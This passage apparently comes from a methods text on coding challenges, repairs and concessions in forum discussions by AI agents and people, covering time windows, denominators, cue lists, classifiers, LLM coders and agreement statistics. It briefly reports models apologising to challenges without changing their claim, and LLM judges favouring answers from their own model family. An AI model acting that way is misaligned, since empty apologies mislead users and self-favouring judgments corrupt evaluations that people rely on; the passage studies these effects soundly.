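A repair posted the morning after a challenge counts under a 24-hour window but not under a one-hour window. Zhang and colleagues recalculated their repair rate for several windows. In each, the repair had to come from the challenged author and contain a phrase from the cue list. The rates are averages over five communities on each platform.

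| Where a repair counts | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply to the challenge | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Next 3 comments in the thread | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Next 5 comments | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Next 10 comments | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Within 1 hour | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Within 6 hours | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Within 24 hours | 9.4% | 0.5% |

The Reddit rate nearly triples from the first row to the last, while the Moltbook rate never exceeds 0.5%. A longer window therefore widens the gap in percentage points. The Moltbook figures are based on very few cases, since 0.5% is about five repaired episodes out of 769.

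On Reddit, fewer repairs appear within the three-comment window than in direct replies, because in a busy thread three other people can comment before the challenged author comes back. On r/todayilearned, the repair rate is 0.7% within the next three comments and 7.7% within 24 hours. Moltbook's philosophy community shows the opposite pattern, with about four repairs within the next five comments but none within six hours, evidently because five comments took longer than six hours to arrive. Windows measured in comments and windows measured in hours are not interchangeable when one forum is much faster than the other.

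Long time windows also let in irrelevant comments, because they accept any comment by the challenged author that contains a repair cue such as "sorry" or "thanks for". Part of the rise to 9.4% may come from authors being polite to somebody else. Applying the same windows after unchallenged comments would show how large that part is.

The rates in the table can't be compared directly with the paper's headline repair rates because they come from fewer episodes. For the window check, Zhang and colleagues used only the nested comments from which they could rebuild the reply graph. This left 621,436 episodes on Reddit and 769 on Moltbook, which is 14% and 23% fewer than the 724,664 and 1,005 in the headline analysis. As a result, the direct repair rates differ slightly from the headline averages of 2.6% and 0.0%, even though the definition of direct repair is the same. The gap between the headline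 2.6% and the 9.4% for 24 hours reflects both a different window and a different set of episodes.

Measuring replies within a time window also requires observing comments for long enough. If data collection stops ten minutes after a comment appears, a reply that came an hour later won't be in the data. For a one-hour rate, Eziz counts only comments that either drew a reply within the hour or were observed for the full hour. Counted this way, 9.42% of Moltbook comments received a direct reply within five minutes and 9.82% within an hour. The share that received a reply at any time in the archive is lower, at 9.60%, because its denominator includes comments from the last minutes of data collection.

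On Moltbook, 98% of replies came within five minutes. Reddit replies were more common and much slower, so a very short window for counting replies would make the two platforms look more alike than they are.

### What to divide by

A rate per message divides the number of acts by the number of messages. A rate per opportunity divides the number of acts by the number of occasions on which the act could have happened, such as dividing repairs by challenges. A rate per thread is the share of threads in which the act occurs at least once.

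Suppose two forums have 1,000 comments each. The first has 100 challenges and 40 repairs, and the second has 10 challenges and 4 repairs. The repair rate per comment is 4% on the first and 0.4% on the second, but the rate per challenge is 40% on both. The first forum has ten times as many repairs, although people on both forums are equally likely to make a repair when challenged.

The challenge rate for threads also depends on whether the denominator includes threads where no reply could have been a challenge. Hua and colleagues analyzed 85 Moltbook gossip threads, of which 13 contain a challenge and 24 have no usable reply. The challenge rate is 15.3% of all 85 threads or 21.3% of the 61 with a usable reply. Every PTT thread had a usable reply, so the PTT rate is the same with either denominator.

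The same study shows how much the choice of denominator can change the gap between two platforms. Hua and colleagues left out gossip about human celebrities and found gossip in 13.8% of sampled PTT posts and 2.3% of sampled Moltbook posts, a ratio of about 6. If the automated token posts are removed from the denominator, the Moltbook rate rises to 5.3% and the ratio falls to about 2.6.

The smaller ratio is better for judging whether agents gossip less than people in conversation, and the larger one for judging what a visitor would find on the site. Even the larger ratio leaves out some automated material, because Hua and colleagues excluded 449,161 Moltbook posts from channels with almost no discussion before sampling. If those posts contained no gossip either, putting them back would raise the larger ratio to nearly 8.

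Excluding celebrities matters as much as the token posts do. With celebrities included, the PTT rate is 35.4% and the ratios are about 14 and 6. The exclusion affects the two sides differently, because it removes human celebrities while well-known agents on Moltbook still count as peers. On PTT's basketball board, the exclusion cuts the gossip rate from 47.9% to 1.4%. The difference has the same direction in every version, but its size depends heavily on decisions unrelated to how well the coder recognizes gossip.

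Rates per message and per thread also give different weight to large threads. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 0.16% of Moltbook posts hold 52.8% of all comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots. These threads dominate any rate per message but barely affect a rate per thread. Eziz found a milder effect. Taking only one comment from each thread lowered the share of comments with a reply from 9.60% to 7.21%.

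### Why long threads contain more challenges

The share of threads with at least one challenge grows with thread length even if people challenge at a constant rate. Suppose each reply independently has a 10% chance of being a challenge. The chance that a thread of *n* replies contains at least one is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for 3 replies, 65% for 10 and 88% for 20. By this measure, a forum with 20 replies per thread would look about three times as contentious as a forum with 3, even though a reply on either is equally likely to be a challenge.

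If the challenge rate is *p* per reply, the formula predicts that a share 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of threads with *n* replies will contain at least one challenge. We can check this with Hua and colleagues' PTT data because the coded challenge rate stays near 26% from the first reply to the later ones. The table compares the observed share of threads with a challenge to the share the formula predicts at that rate.

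| Replies counted per thread | Observed | Predicted at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 26.0% | 26% |
| First 2 | 33.1% | 45% |
| First 3 | 40.2% | 59% |
| First 5 | 49.1% | 78% |
| All coded (12.5 on average) | 65.1% | about 98% |

The observed share rises with length, but much more slowly than predicted, because the formula wrongly assumes that replies are independent. Some threads turn into arguments with many challenges, while others stay in agreement. In the extreme case, if every reply in a quarter of the threads were a challenge and no other replies were, the share would stay at 25% regardless of thread length.

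A thread-level gap between agents and humans can therefore come from differences in challenge rate, thread length or clustering. Long threads also accumulate false positives. Cutting all threads to the same number of replies, as Hua and colleagues do in one of their checks, removes the effect of length but not of clustering, so two groups that challenge equally often per reply could still differ in how many of their threads contain a challenge.

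## Cue lists, trained classifiers and language models as coders

A person could code the bus thread in a few minutes, but coding hundreds of thousands of Reddit comments takes a program. Researchers can use three kinds. A cue list looks for fixed phrases. A trained classifier generalizes from messages that people have labelled. An LLM coder is a large language model that receives the codebook as a prompt and applies it to each message. Each kind miscodes different messages, so the choice can change the result of a comparison between agents and people.

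### Cue lists

A cue list gives each message a yes or no label based on its text. Zhang and colleagues use case-insensitive substring matching, which checks whether any phrase on the list occurs anywhere in the comment as a run of characters, ignoring capitals. This takes very little computation and gives the same answer every time, and anyone can see why a comment got its label.

Substring matching also ignores where words begin and end. "Stop" matches "nonstop" and "rule" matches "ruler". Other collisions are harder to foresee. The challenge cue "how so" occurs inside "show some", and "no," occurs at the end of "piano,". The repair cue "I agree" occurs inside "the AI agreed". That phrase is probably more common among AI agents than on a human forum about shower thoughts, so the false alarms wouldn't fall evenly on the two sides. (Here they did little damage, because the list found almost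 no repairs on Moltbook.)

Matching whole words would prevent these collisions, but many of the cues also appear in sentences that don't challenge or repair anything. "I can't stop reading this" and "as a rule" both contain challenge cues without objecting to anything. "Wrong" appears in "nothing wrong with that" and in "I was wrong", so a retraction can be counted as a challenge. Among the repair cues, "thanks for" also matches ordinary politeness, and "updated" may well refer to a driver on a forum for people who build computers.

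Zhang and colleagues' stricter list leaves out all five of these cues and several others. Using this list reduced the number of detected challenges by 67% on Reddit and 77% on Moltbook, so most of the original challenges had been detected only through the ambiguous cues.

Cue lists also miss wording they don't include, such as Ana's "I take that back." The repair cues were usually right when they matched, but they found only 48% of the repairs that human annotators identified. Most of the missed repairs were clarifications without a set phrase, evidence offered in place of a concession, and hedged or partial agreement.

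Apologies are an especially unreliable sign of repair when the writer is a language model. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with scripted objections such as "That's completely false" and coded 32,340 replies. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those left the original claim unchanged, so a cue list that counts "sorry" as repair would miscode most of them. These models were chat assistants answering a user, and agents on a forum may apologize less, but the habit is common enough that "sorry" needs checking separately on text by agents.

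Surface rules do better when a function has a regular grammatical form. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve Connect Four and Othello puzzles with an AI assistant. They used verb forms and similar features to sort participants' messages by whether they referred to the past, the future or the current position. Agreement with a human coder was highest for messages about the past, which the past tense usually marks (kappa = 0.83). It was lower for messages about the future (0.51) and the current position (0.22).

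### Concessions on ChangeMyView

Concession has no such regular form in English. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, studied whether conceding something makes a comment more persuasive on ChangeMyView, where people award a point to whoever changes their mind. They looked at exchanges in which one person makes a point and a second person acknowledges that it is valid, then asserts something that contrasts with it. This covers only partial concessions, because someone who gives up the claim altogether doesn't go on to assert a contrast.

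They searched for four discourse markers, "but", "though", "however" and "while", which made up 85% of the candidate markers in their data. "But" occurred 10,311 times and "concede" only 21 times, so searching for verbs that name the act would have found very few concessions. The common markers also have many other uses. An expert labelled 980 occurrences of the four and found 229 concessions of the right kind, so a program that counted every occurrence as a concession would have been wrong about three times in four.

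Musi and colleagues then recruited crowd workers and, in a pilot, gave them only the definition. The workers also marked concessions to imaginary opponents and to common knowledge, such as a sentence beginning "of course, runners use the lower body more". The definition requires that another participant actually made the conceded point, but the workers evidently didn't apply that requirement without further guidance. The revised guidelines in effect gave them a cue list, explaining that "of course" and "sure" tend to signal common ground, while "agree" and "understand" tend to signal a reply to somebody.

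In the full task, five workers labelled each of 2,440 occurrences, divided into two equal sets. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.31 for one set and 0.22 for the other, not far above the chance level of zero. The workers saw only one or two sentences, without the comment being answered, so they had to guess from the wording whether another participant had made the point, which may account for some of the disagreement. They split three to two on about a fifth of the occurrences, and leaving those out raised kappa to 0.43 and 0.35.

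Musi and colleagues also built a better cue list. Starting from "I agree" and "you are right", a program searched for similar phrases used in the same position, and they reduced the results to 116 patterns such as "I fully agree that". The list had a precision of 66% and a recall of 44% on the set they had used to adjust it, but only 48% and 25% on the other set. A cue list can thus fit one sample too closely to work as well on another, even one from the same forum and period.

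Concessions were about equally common in comments that changed someone's mind and in comments that didn't. The labels were so noisy that a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

### Trained classifiers

To train a classifier, researchers give a learning program messages with their correct labels, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its labels mostly match. It can then give each new message a score, often a probability. The researchers choose the threshold above which a message gets the label, and a high threshold is called conservative.

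The classifier that Musi and colleagues trained is typical of its time. They converted each passage into features, including its words, pronouns, modal verbs, hedges and similarity to the opening post. Starting from the expert's 980 labels, the program repeatedly labelled new passages and added the ones it was most confident about to its training data. Combined with the phrase list, it reached an F1 of 57% on the first set and 46% on the second. F1 combines precision and recall in one number that is high only if both are high. (It is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).)

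Accuracy can fall much further when the text comes from a different source than the training data (domain shift). Musi and colleagues also tried a discourse-marker classifier that other researchers had trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. Its F1 was about 57% on newspaper text, but its F1 for concessions on ChangeMyView was 6%, with a recall of only 4%. Part of the drop comes from definitions, since the newspaper labels didn't separate concessions to another speaker from other kinds. But a researcher who trusted the classifier because of its newspaper score would have concluded that people on ChangeMyView hardly ever concede.

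Later classifiers need no handmade features because they start from a language model such as BERT, which has already learned a good deal about English from unlabelled text. They still carry over poorly to new datasets. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) compared such models across datasets of arguments and found that they largely learn what is peculiar to the dataset they were trained on. Manipulating the text to test how far the models relied on signals of argument lowered F1 by at most 0.05, so most of their success came from something else. Training on several datasets at once helped, but it couldn't remove the conflicts between datasets whose makers had defined an argument differently.

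Nearly all labelled arguments come from people, which is a serious concern for comparisons with agents. A classifier may have learned to associate disagreement with bluntness, sarcasm or short replies, which are common in human quarrels. It would then miss an agent that disagrees politely and at length. One trained classifier found almost no conflict on Moltbook, but we can't tell from that result alone whether the agents were agreeing or the classifier didn't recognize how they disagree.

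Researchers now use language models for much of this work, sometimes alongside a simpler model. Zhou and colleagues trained a regression model on GPT-4's labels for the Wikipedia disputes to predict how each dispute ended. It predicted outcomes at least as well as neural classifiers trained directly on the text and relied less on superficial patterns.

### How an LLM coder works

An LLM coder needs no training examples, because the instructions are in the prompt. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, published a complete prompt for labelling what tutors do in online lessons, and its structure would suit a forum just as well. The prompt first describes the model as an expert coder who must choose the single best label for one message. The codebook follows, with an explanation of each label, clear examples, borderline cases and examples of what the label excludes.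 The model is then instructed to use the whole conversation as context but label only the current message, and to answer "None" if no label fits. The prompt ends with the earlier conversation and the message to be coded.

The model must reply in JSON, a format that a program can read, with fields for the label, a reason of two to four sentences, and a low, medium or high level of uncertainty. For message 5 in the bus thread, the program would supply messages 1 to 4 as context. A good reply would label the message "challenge", explain that the February delays predate the bike lane, and perhaps rate the uncertainty as low.

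The reason helps people review the labels, but it may not show how the model chose one. With this prompt, the model writes the label before the reason, so unless it reasons before answering, it has already chosen the label when it starts to justify it.

Researchers divide the coding task in different ways. Alnasser and colleagues use a separate prompt for each question about a reply, such as what happened to the claim and what evidence the reply offers. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, use 41 persuasion strategies, so their prompt has the model choose one of 11 broad categories and then a strategy within it. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, ask about one label at a time and allow the answers present, absent and undecidable. This last design lets a message receive several labels, so it suits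 messages like Ana's "fair point", which is both a concession and the start of a counterargument.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers usually reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Petrova and colleagues set it to 0.1. Others run the prompt several times and compare the results to measure how stable the labels are. Stable labels can still be wrong, however, because a model that mistakes every "good point, but" for a concession will do so on every run.

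### How closely LLM coders match people

Researchers usually test an LLM coder by having two people label a sample and checking whether the LLM agrees with them as closely as they agree with each other. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), GPT-4o labelled the functions of 105 dialogue turns. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.1 labelled persuasion strategies and types of proposition. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), an LLM coded each paragraph's role in the argument, using essays from public debates. Alnasser and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to code whether a challenged model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim, and whether it apologized. The table gives the kappas, with two figures where a study compared the LLM with each person separately.

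| What was coded | Two people | LLM and people |
|---|---|---|
| Function of a dialogue turn | 0.84 | 0.82, 0.77 |
| Persuasion strategy | 0.66 | 0.57, 0.74 |
| Type of proposition | 0.45 | 0.45, 0.68 |
| Paragraph's role in an argument | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| What happened to a challenged claim | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Explicit apology | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In each row the LLM does about as well as a second person would. Results vary far more between rows than between the two columns, which suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from the labels.

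Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same on a larger scale. They took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and had 13 language models and three people code them with the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, alpha among the people fell to 0.28, and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another mainly on texts where the people had disagreed. Crowd workers agreed with the three people much less than the models did.

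This is good evidence that a recent model can stand in for a careful person who has just been handed the codebook, but weaker evidence about trained coders. The three human coders were the researchers themselves, who had no training, pilot round or discussion of hard cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed better. They deliberately left out training because it would have given the human coders information that the models didn't have, but that information is a large part of what makes trained coders good.

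He and colleagues come closer to testing language models against trained coders. Two experts had spent six months coding tutoring sessions together, discussing disagreements and revising their codebook. A panel of six language models then applied the finished 30-label codebook to 4,032 tutor messages and matched the experts' agreed label 57.8% of the time. The experts had evidently come to share an understanding that they hadn't fully written down. They then labelled some difficult cases and explained their reasons, and an LLM used these explanations to revise the original codebook. This raised the match to 64.9%, a real improvement for a few hours' work, though about a third of the messages still received a different label.

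Coders with similar kappas can also make different mistakes. Alnasser and colleagues compared their LLM coder with their two human coders on the replies where the humans agreed. On most questions, the LLM gave the same answer as the humans for 84% to 96% of these replies. On what happened to the claim, it matched them for only 44.9%, even though its kappa of 0.52 was almost as high as the one between the two humans. Much of the mismatch was between degrees of revision. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the match rose to 85.2% and kappa to 0.67.

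Merging labels often raises agreement this much. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), a model's kappa with a human coder rose from 0.53 to 0.88 when 51 speech acts were merged into five broad ones. However, a model that softens its claim after a challenge has partly conceded, and merging "modified" with "maintained" groups it with models that conceded nothing. The merged labels are more reliable, but they measure only full concession.

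Researchers also need to check agreement for each act. Li and colleagues used a panel of three models to label participants' messages during the puzzles, deciding each act by majority vote. On 60 messages, the panel's overall kappa with one of the researchers was 0.77, but it was 0.93 for requests for a solution, 0.75 for thinking aloud and 0.56 for questions that revealed a gap in knowledge. On a second sample of 150, labelled by a human coder who hadn't seen the panel's labels, kappa was 0.94 for requests but fell to 0.62 for thinking aloud. Requests like "What should I do now?" are easy to recognize, while reasoning takes many forms. By analogy, we might expect an LLM coder to be better at finding "source?" than at recognizing Ben's remark about the log as a challenge.

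### Prompt wording and strictness

An early study showed that the wording of a prompt can affect a model's ratings considerably. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rate arguments as low, medium or high on 15 aspects of quality. GPT-3.5 mostly answered "medium" when given definitions written for experts, but answered "high" more often when given simplified definitions of the same aspects. Asking for a justification also changed the ratings noticeably, especially PaLM 2's. PaLM 2 gave no rating in about 23% of cases, mostly because of content policies on offensive or graphic material. Such refusals could bias a challenge rate, since heated replies would be the most likely to go unlabelled.

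Those models are long out of date, but Nakamura and colleagues tested recent ones and found that, for most of them, small changes to the prompt mainly affected the texts that people also disagreed about. Assigning the model a role, such as expert coder, made little difference compared with stating the classification rules clearly. The coding of clear cases is therefore fairly stable, but comparisons between agents and people can still be distorted. If agents write more borderline messages than people do (say, because they wrap objections in praise), changing the prompt's wording will move the agents' rate more than the human rate.

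A better codebook helps both people and models. For one study with poor agreement, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with these coders. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Kim and Mitchell also found that accuracy was lower with longer codebooks, but they used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. The advice to keep a codebook short therefore probably applies mainly to weak models.

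Letting a model improve the codebook by itself is less promising. In a preliminary test by He and colleagues, models applying the experts' first codebook reached 55.0% accuracy. When each of three automatic methods revised the codebook without expert labels, accuracy fell to between 48.7% and 51.5%. The revising model had information about where other models disagreed, but not about which side the experts would take.

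Models given the same prompt can still differ in how readily they assign a label. Zhang and colleagues used two models to code whether a substantive repair followed each challenge. GPT-5.4 coded a repair in 47.4% of a sample of Reddit episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.2%. On Moltbook the rates were 2.4% and 1.5%. Both models coded repairs far more often on Reddit, but the gap was 45 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 21 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any figure quoted for the difference between people and agents therefore needs to be accompanied by the name of the model that did the coding.

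Petrova and colleagues saw even larger differences for a rarer act. They used three models to label 10,600 messages from 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Qwen3 found attempts to induce guilt in 104 conversations, Mistral Small in 35 and Phi-4 in 36, but only 16 conversations were flagged by all three. Mistral Small and Phi-4 had similar totals, but the reported overlaps imply that they flagged only about 20 of the same conversations.

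Yet the main result was the same with every model. Donations were about 23 percentage points less common in conversations with guilt induction than in those without it. So labels can be good enough to detect a large association but still give a poor estimate of how common the act is. Studies that compare agents with people usually report how common an act is, which is harder to measure than a large association.

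### Panels and deliberation

If models differ, researchers can use several and take a vote. Voting works well when coders make independent mistakes, because the other coders usually outvote the one who is wrong. It works less well with language models, which learn from similar data and tend to misread the same messages.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for ten models that judged which of two answers was better. The correlation between the errors of two models averaged 0.206. For *n* coders with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent coders is

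*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which here comes to about 3.5. At the same correlation, a panel of three is worth about 2.1. Using models from different companies or varying the prompt didn't remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones and did no better together than the best of them alone.

These studies are about judging quality, and errors in coding discourse acts may be more or less correlated than the errors they found. Still, if all three models on a panel label a message a challenge, their agreement shouldn't be counted as three independent confirmations. Disagreement is more informative because it tends to occur on messages that people also find ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending those messages to human reviewers and using them to improve the codebook. Reviewers also need a random sample,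 because checking only disagreements won't catch a misreading that all the models share.

Giving language models different personas does little to make them more independent as coders. He and colleagues asked four models to code as each of two experts, using descriptions drawn from the experts' doctoral theses. Kappa was roughly 0.68 to 0.90 between the same model's codes under the two personas, but only about 0.48 to 0.64 between different models with the same persona.

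Human coders often settle disagreements by talking them over, and researchers have tried this with models. He and colleagues took 336 messages on which their two experts had initially disagreed. They gave each of two GPT-4o coders one expert's label and had them debate for up to ten rounds. In 52.1% of cases, the debate ended in the label the experts eventually agreed on, or 47.6% when the models also had personas. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would have matched their decision about 50% of the time.

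Kim and Mitchell's results are more mixed. Two GPT-4o mini coders labelled data from education, law, sociology and medicine, debated their disagreements for up to three rounds, and wrote a new rule whenever they resolved one. They then recoded all the data using the debates and the new rules. Kappa between the two coders was above 0.85 throughout, but F1 against the original human labels averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Since both coders were the same model, their high agreement mostly shows that the model is consistent with itself.

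Oddly, accuracy in the second round was higher where the debates had been longer and had ended in agreement less often. Kim and Mitchell think that arguing over borderline cases clarifies where a label applies, even without agreement. That is plausible, but they didn't assign debate length at random, so the labels that led to long debates may have differed in other ways. An unresolved debate is at least a useful warning, since average accuracy was 0.60 where one of the models had answered "undecidable" or the two had conflicted.

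### Coders related to the agents they code

When a language model codes messages written by agents, some of those messages may come from its own family (models from the same developer). Experiments on grading show that models can favour their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for the quality of the answers and found that GPT and Claude judges still gave higher scores to models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges placed the same answers. Seven of eight judges still favoured their own answers when given no grading criteria, so the preference didn't come only from how they read the criteria.

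Such figures need careful interpretation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that a simple comparison can make a judge's preference for better answers look like favouritism, and other work linking self-preference to how predictable a judge finds the text. Predictability could matter for coding too. An LLM coder might wrongly raise the agents' concession rate by accepting "you raise a fair point" as a real concession because it would write the same thing. It might also make the rate more accurate by picking up subtle concessions in a familiar style that another coder would miss. Coding an act is a different task from grading an answer, so we can't tell from the grading experiments which effect is larger, or whether either is large enough to matter.

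In a comparison between models and people, any such effect applies only to the models' replies, because no human poster belongs to the coder's family, so it is a possible source of differential error. Alnasser and colleagues used Llama 3.3 as their main coder, and it was also one of the 14 models whose replies it coded. Their second coder, GPT-5.4 mini, is from the same family as GPT-5.2, which was also among the 14.

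Repeating the coding with a model from another family, as Zhang and colleagues did, guards against a bias peculiar to one family, but not against a bias that language models share, such as reading any polite machine-written reply as cooperative. On Moltbook, researchers also often can't tell which model wrote a post, so they can't be sure of choosing a coder from a different family. If people code a sample from both forums, researchers can compare the LLM's error rates on agents and humans without knowing which model wrote each post.

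## Measuring agreement between coders

A sample coded by people can show how often an LLM coder goes wrong, but only if other people would label it in much the same way. To check this, researchers have two or more coders label the same messages separately and measure how often they agree. Virginia Tech's teaching guide *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* warns that labels the coders have already discussed can't be used to measure agreement. Low agreement means that somebody is often wrong or that the codebook allows more than one answer. Even when agreement is high, the labels may be wrong, because coders can share a mistake.

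### Four statistics

When two coders apply one yes-or-no label, each message has four possible outcomes: both coders say yes (*a* messages), only the first does (*b*), only the second does (*c*), or neither does (*d*). Percentage agreement is (*a* + *d*) / *n*, where *n* is the total number of messages.

Coders can reach a high percentage by luck, especially when a label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

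*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each coder had said yes as often as they did, but to randomly chosen messages. If the coders say yes to shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the messages, then *p*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

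*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the share of messages on which the coders differ. *D*ₑ is the share on which they would differ if all their labels were pooled and reassigned at random. For *N* labels, of which *N*₁ are yes and *N*₀ are no, *D*ₑ = 2*N*₁*N*₀ / (*N*(*N* − 1)). Alpha allows more than two coders and works with messages that some coders skipped.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008 for data with high agreement. It has the same form as kappa but uses *p*ₑ = 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average of the two coders' yes rates. For a rare act, AC1's *p*ₑ is close to 0, whereas kappa's is close to 1.

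Researchers who care mainly about the yeses can use positive agreement, which leaves out *d*. It is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), which equals the F1 score from treating one coder as the standard for the other.

### Two LLM coders on two forums

Zhang and colleagues published enough detail to calculate all of these for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two LLM coders used to find repairs after challenges.

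| Who coded a repair | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 | 106 |
| Only GPT-5.4 | 9 | 131 |
| Only Claude | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 980 | 258 |
| Total | 1,004 | 500 |

On Moltbook, GPT-5.4 coded a repair in 24 of 1,004 episodes (2.39%) and Claude in 15 (1.49%). The expected agreement is 0.0239 × 0.0149 + 0.9761 × 0.9851 = 0.96187. The two coders agreed on 995 episodes, so the observed agreement is 995 / 1,004 = 0.99104 and kappa is 0.02917 / 0.03813 = 0.765. On Reddit, the expected agreement is 0.514 and the observed agreement is 0.728, so kappa is 0.214 / 0.486 = 0.440.

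| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 99.1% | 72.8% |
| Kappa | 0.765 | 0.440 |
| Alpha | 0.765 | 0.401 |
| AC1 | 0.991 | 0.502 |
| Positive agreement | 0.769 | 0.609 |

The 99.1% agreement rate is a poor measure of how well the coders recognize repairs, because neither coder found one in 980 of the 995 episodes they agreed on. Many of these were probably very easy. In a subsample of 100 Moltbook episodes, 91 had no comments after the challenge, so "no repair" was the only possible answer. The coders agreed on 99 of the 100 episodes, but only nine required any judgment, and they agreed on eight of those.

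AC1 has the same weakness. A coder that never found a repair would agree with GPT-5.4 on 97.6% of the Moltbook episodes and have an AC1 of 0.98. Its kappa and positive agreement would both be zero.

Kappa is low for the useless coder, but when an act is rare, a handful of messages can change it a lot. If Claude had rejected three more of GPT-5.4's repairs on Moltbook, kappa would have dropped from 0.77 to 0.66, and percentage agreement only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Positive agreement is equally sensitive to a few messages. It also isn't corrected for chance, so it overstates agreement on common acts. Two coders guessing at the rates in the table would reach a positive agreement of about 0.30 on Reddit and 0.02 on Moltbook.

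### The prevalence paradox

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti pointed out in 1990 that coders can have high agreement and a low kappa at the same time, which is known as the prevalence paradox. To see how it arises, suppose two coders each have a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and make their mistakes independently. The table shows what happens when they code forums where the act is common, less common and rare.

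| Base rate | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement | Precision of each coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 94% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 64% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 25% |

The coders are equally skilled in every row. As the act becomes rarer, their percentage agreement and AC1 rise, but kappa falls by two thirds.

Some researchers conclude that kappa is misleading for rare acts. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of users' protests over the withdrawal of an OpenAI model, two coders applied ten labels to 1,482 posts. Their agreement averaged 94.9% and AC1 averaged 0.93, but kappa and alpha were both about 0.51. The study uses AC1 as its main statistic, on the grounds that kappa is too low for very rare labels even when coders agree almost perfectly.

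In the last column of the table, where the base rate is 2%, three quarters of the messages that each coder labels are false alarms. Kappa and positive agreement are low there because the labels are unreliable, yet AC1 is still 0.89. AC1 is therefore a poor choice for a study that counts a rare act, though a low kappa doesn't mean that the coders were careless.

The same table shows why we can't compare kappa from a balanced sample with kappa from a random one. Researchers often pick a test sample in which about half the messages contain the act, because very few messages in a random sample would contain it. These two coders would have a kappa of 0.58 on such a balanced sample and 0.18 on a random sample from the forum with the 2% base rate. We also can't compare kappa from the balanced sample of replies that Hua and colleagues used with kappa from a random sample.

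Many Moltbook episodes had nothing after the challenge, which made false alarms very unlikely. Kappa was therefore higher on Moltbook than on Reddit, even though a lower base rate would normally reduce it. The higher kappa does not show that the two LLM coders worked more carefully on Moltbook.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The best-known cut-offs are those of Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They described these divisions as arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. Ron Artstein and Massimo Poesio, in their 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, leaned towards 0.8 but doubted that one cut-off could suit every purpose.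 Education researchers often accept a kappa of 0.65, but Cohen gave no justification for that value, according to *Testing the Reliability of Inter-Rater Reliability* (Eagan, Brohinsky and colleagues, 2020).

These conventions contradict one another. A handout from UC Santa Barbara (2025) notes that the same kappa can be moderate by a lenient standard and inadequate by a stricter one. Researchers still use the 1977 bands, for example in *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026). *Intrinsic group behaviour* (2017), a study of pedestrians, also cites them while acknowledging that they have no sound mathematical basis. The bands were made for kappa, but some researchers wrongly apply them to raw agreement. *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* (2021) quotes a study that called 75% raw agreement "substantial".

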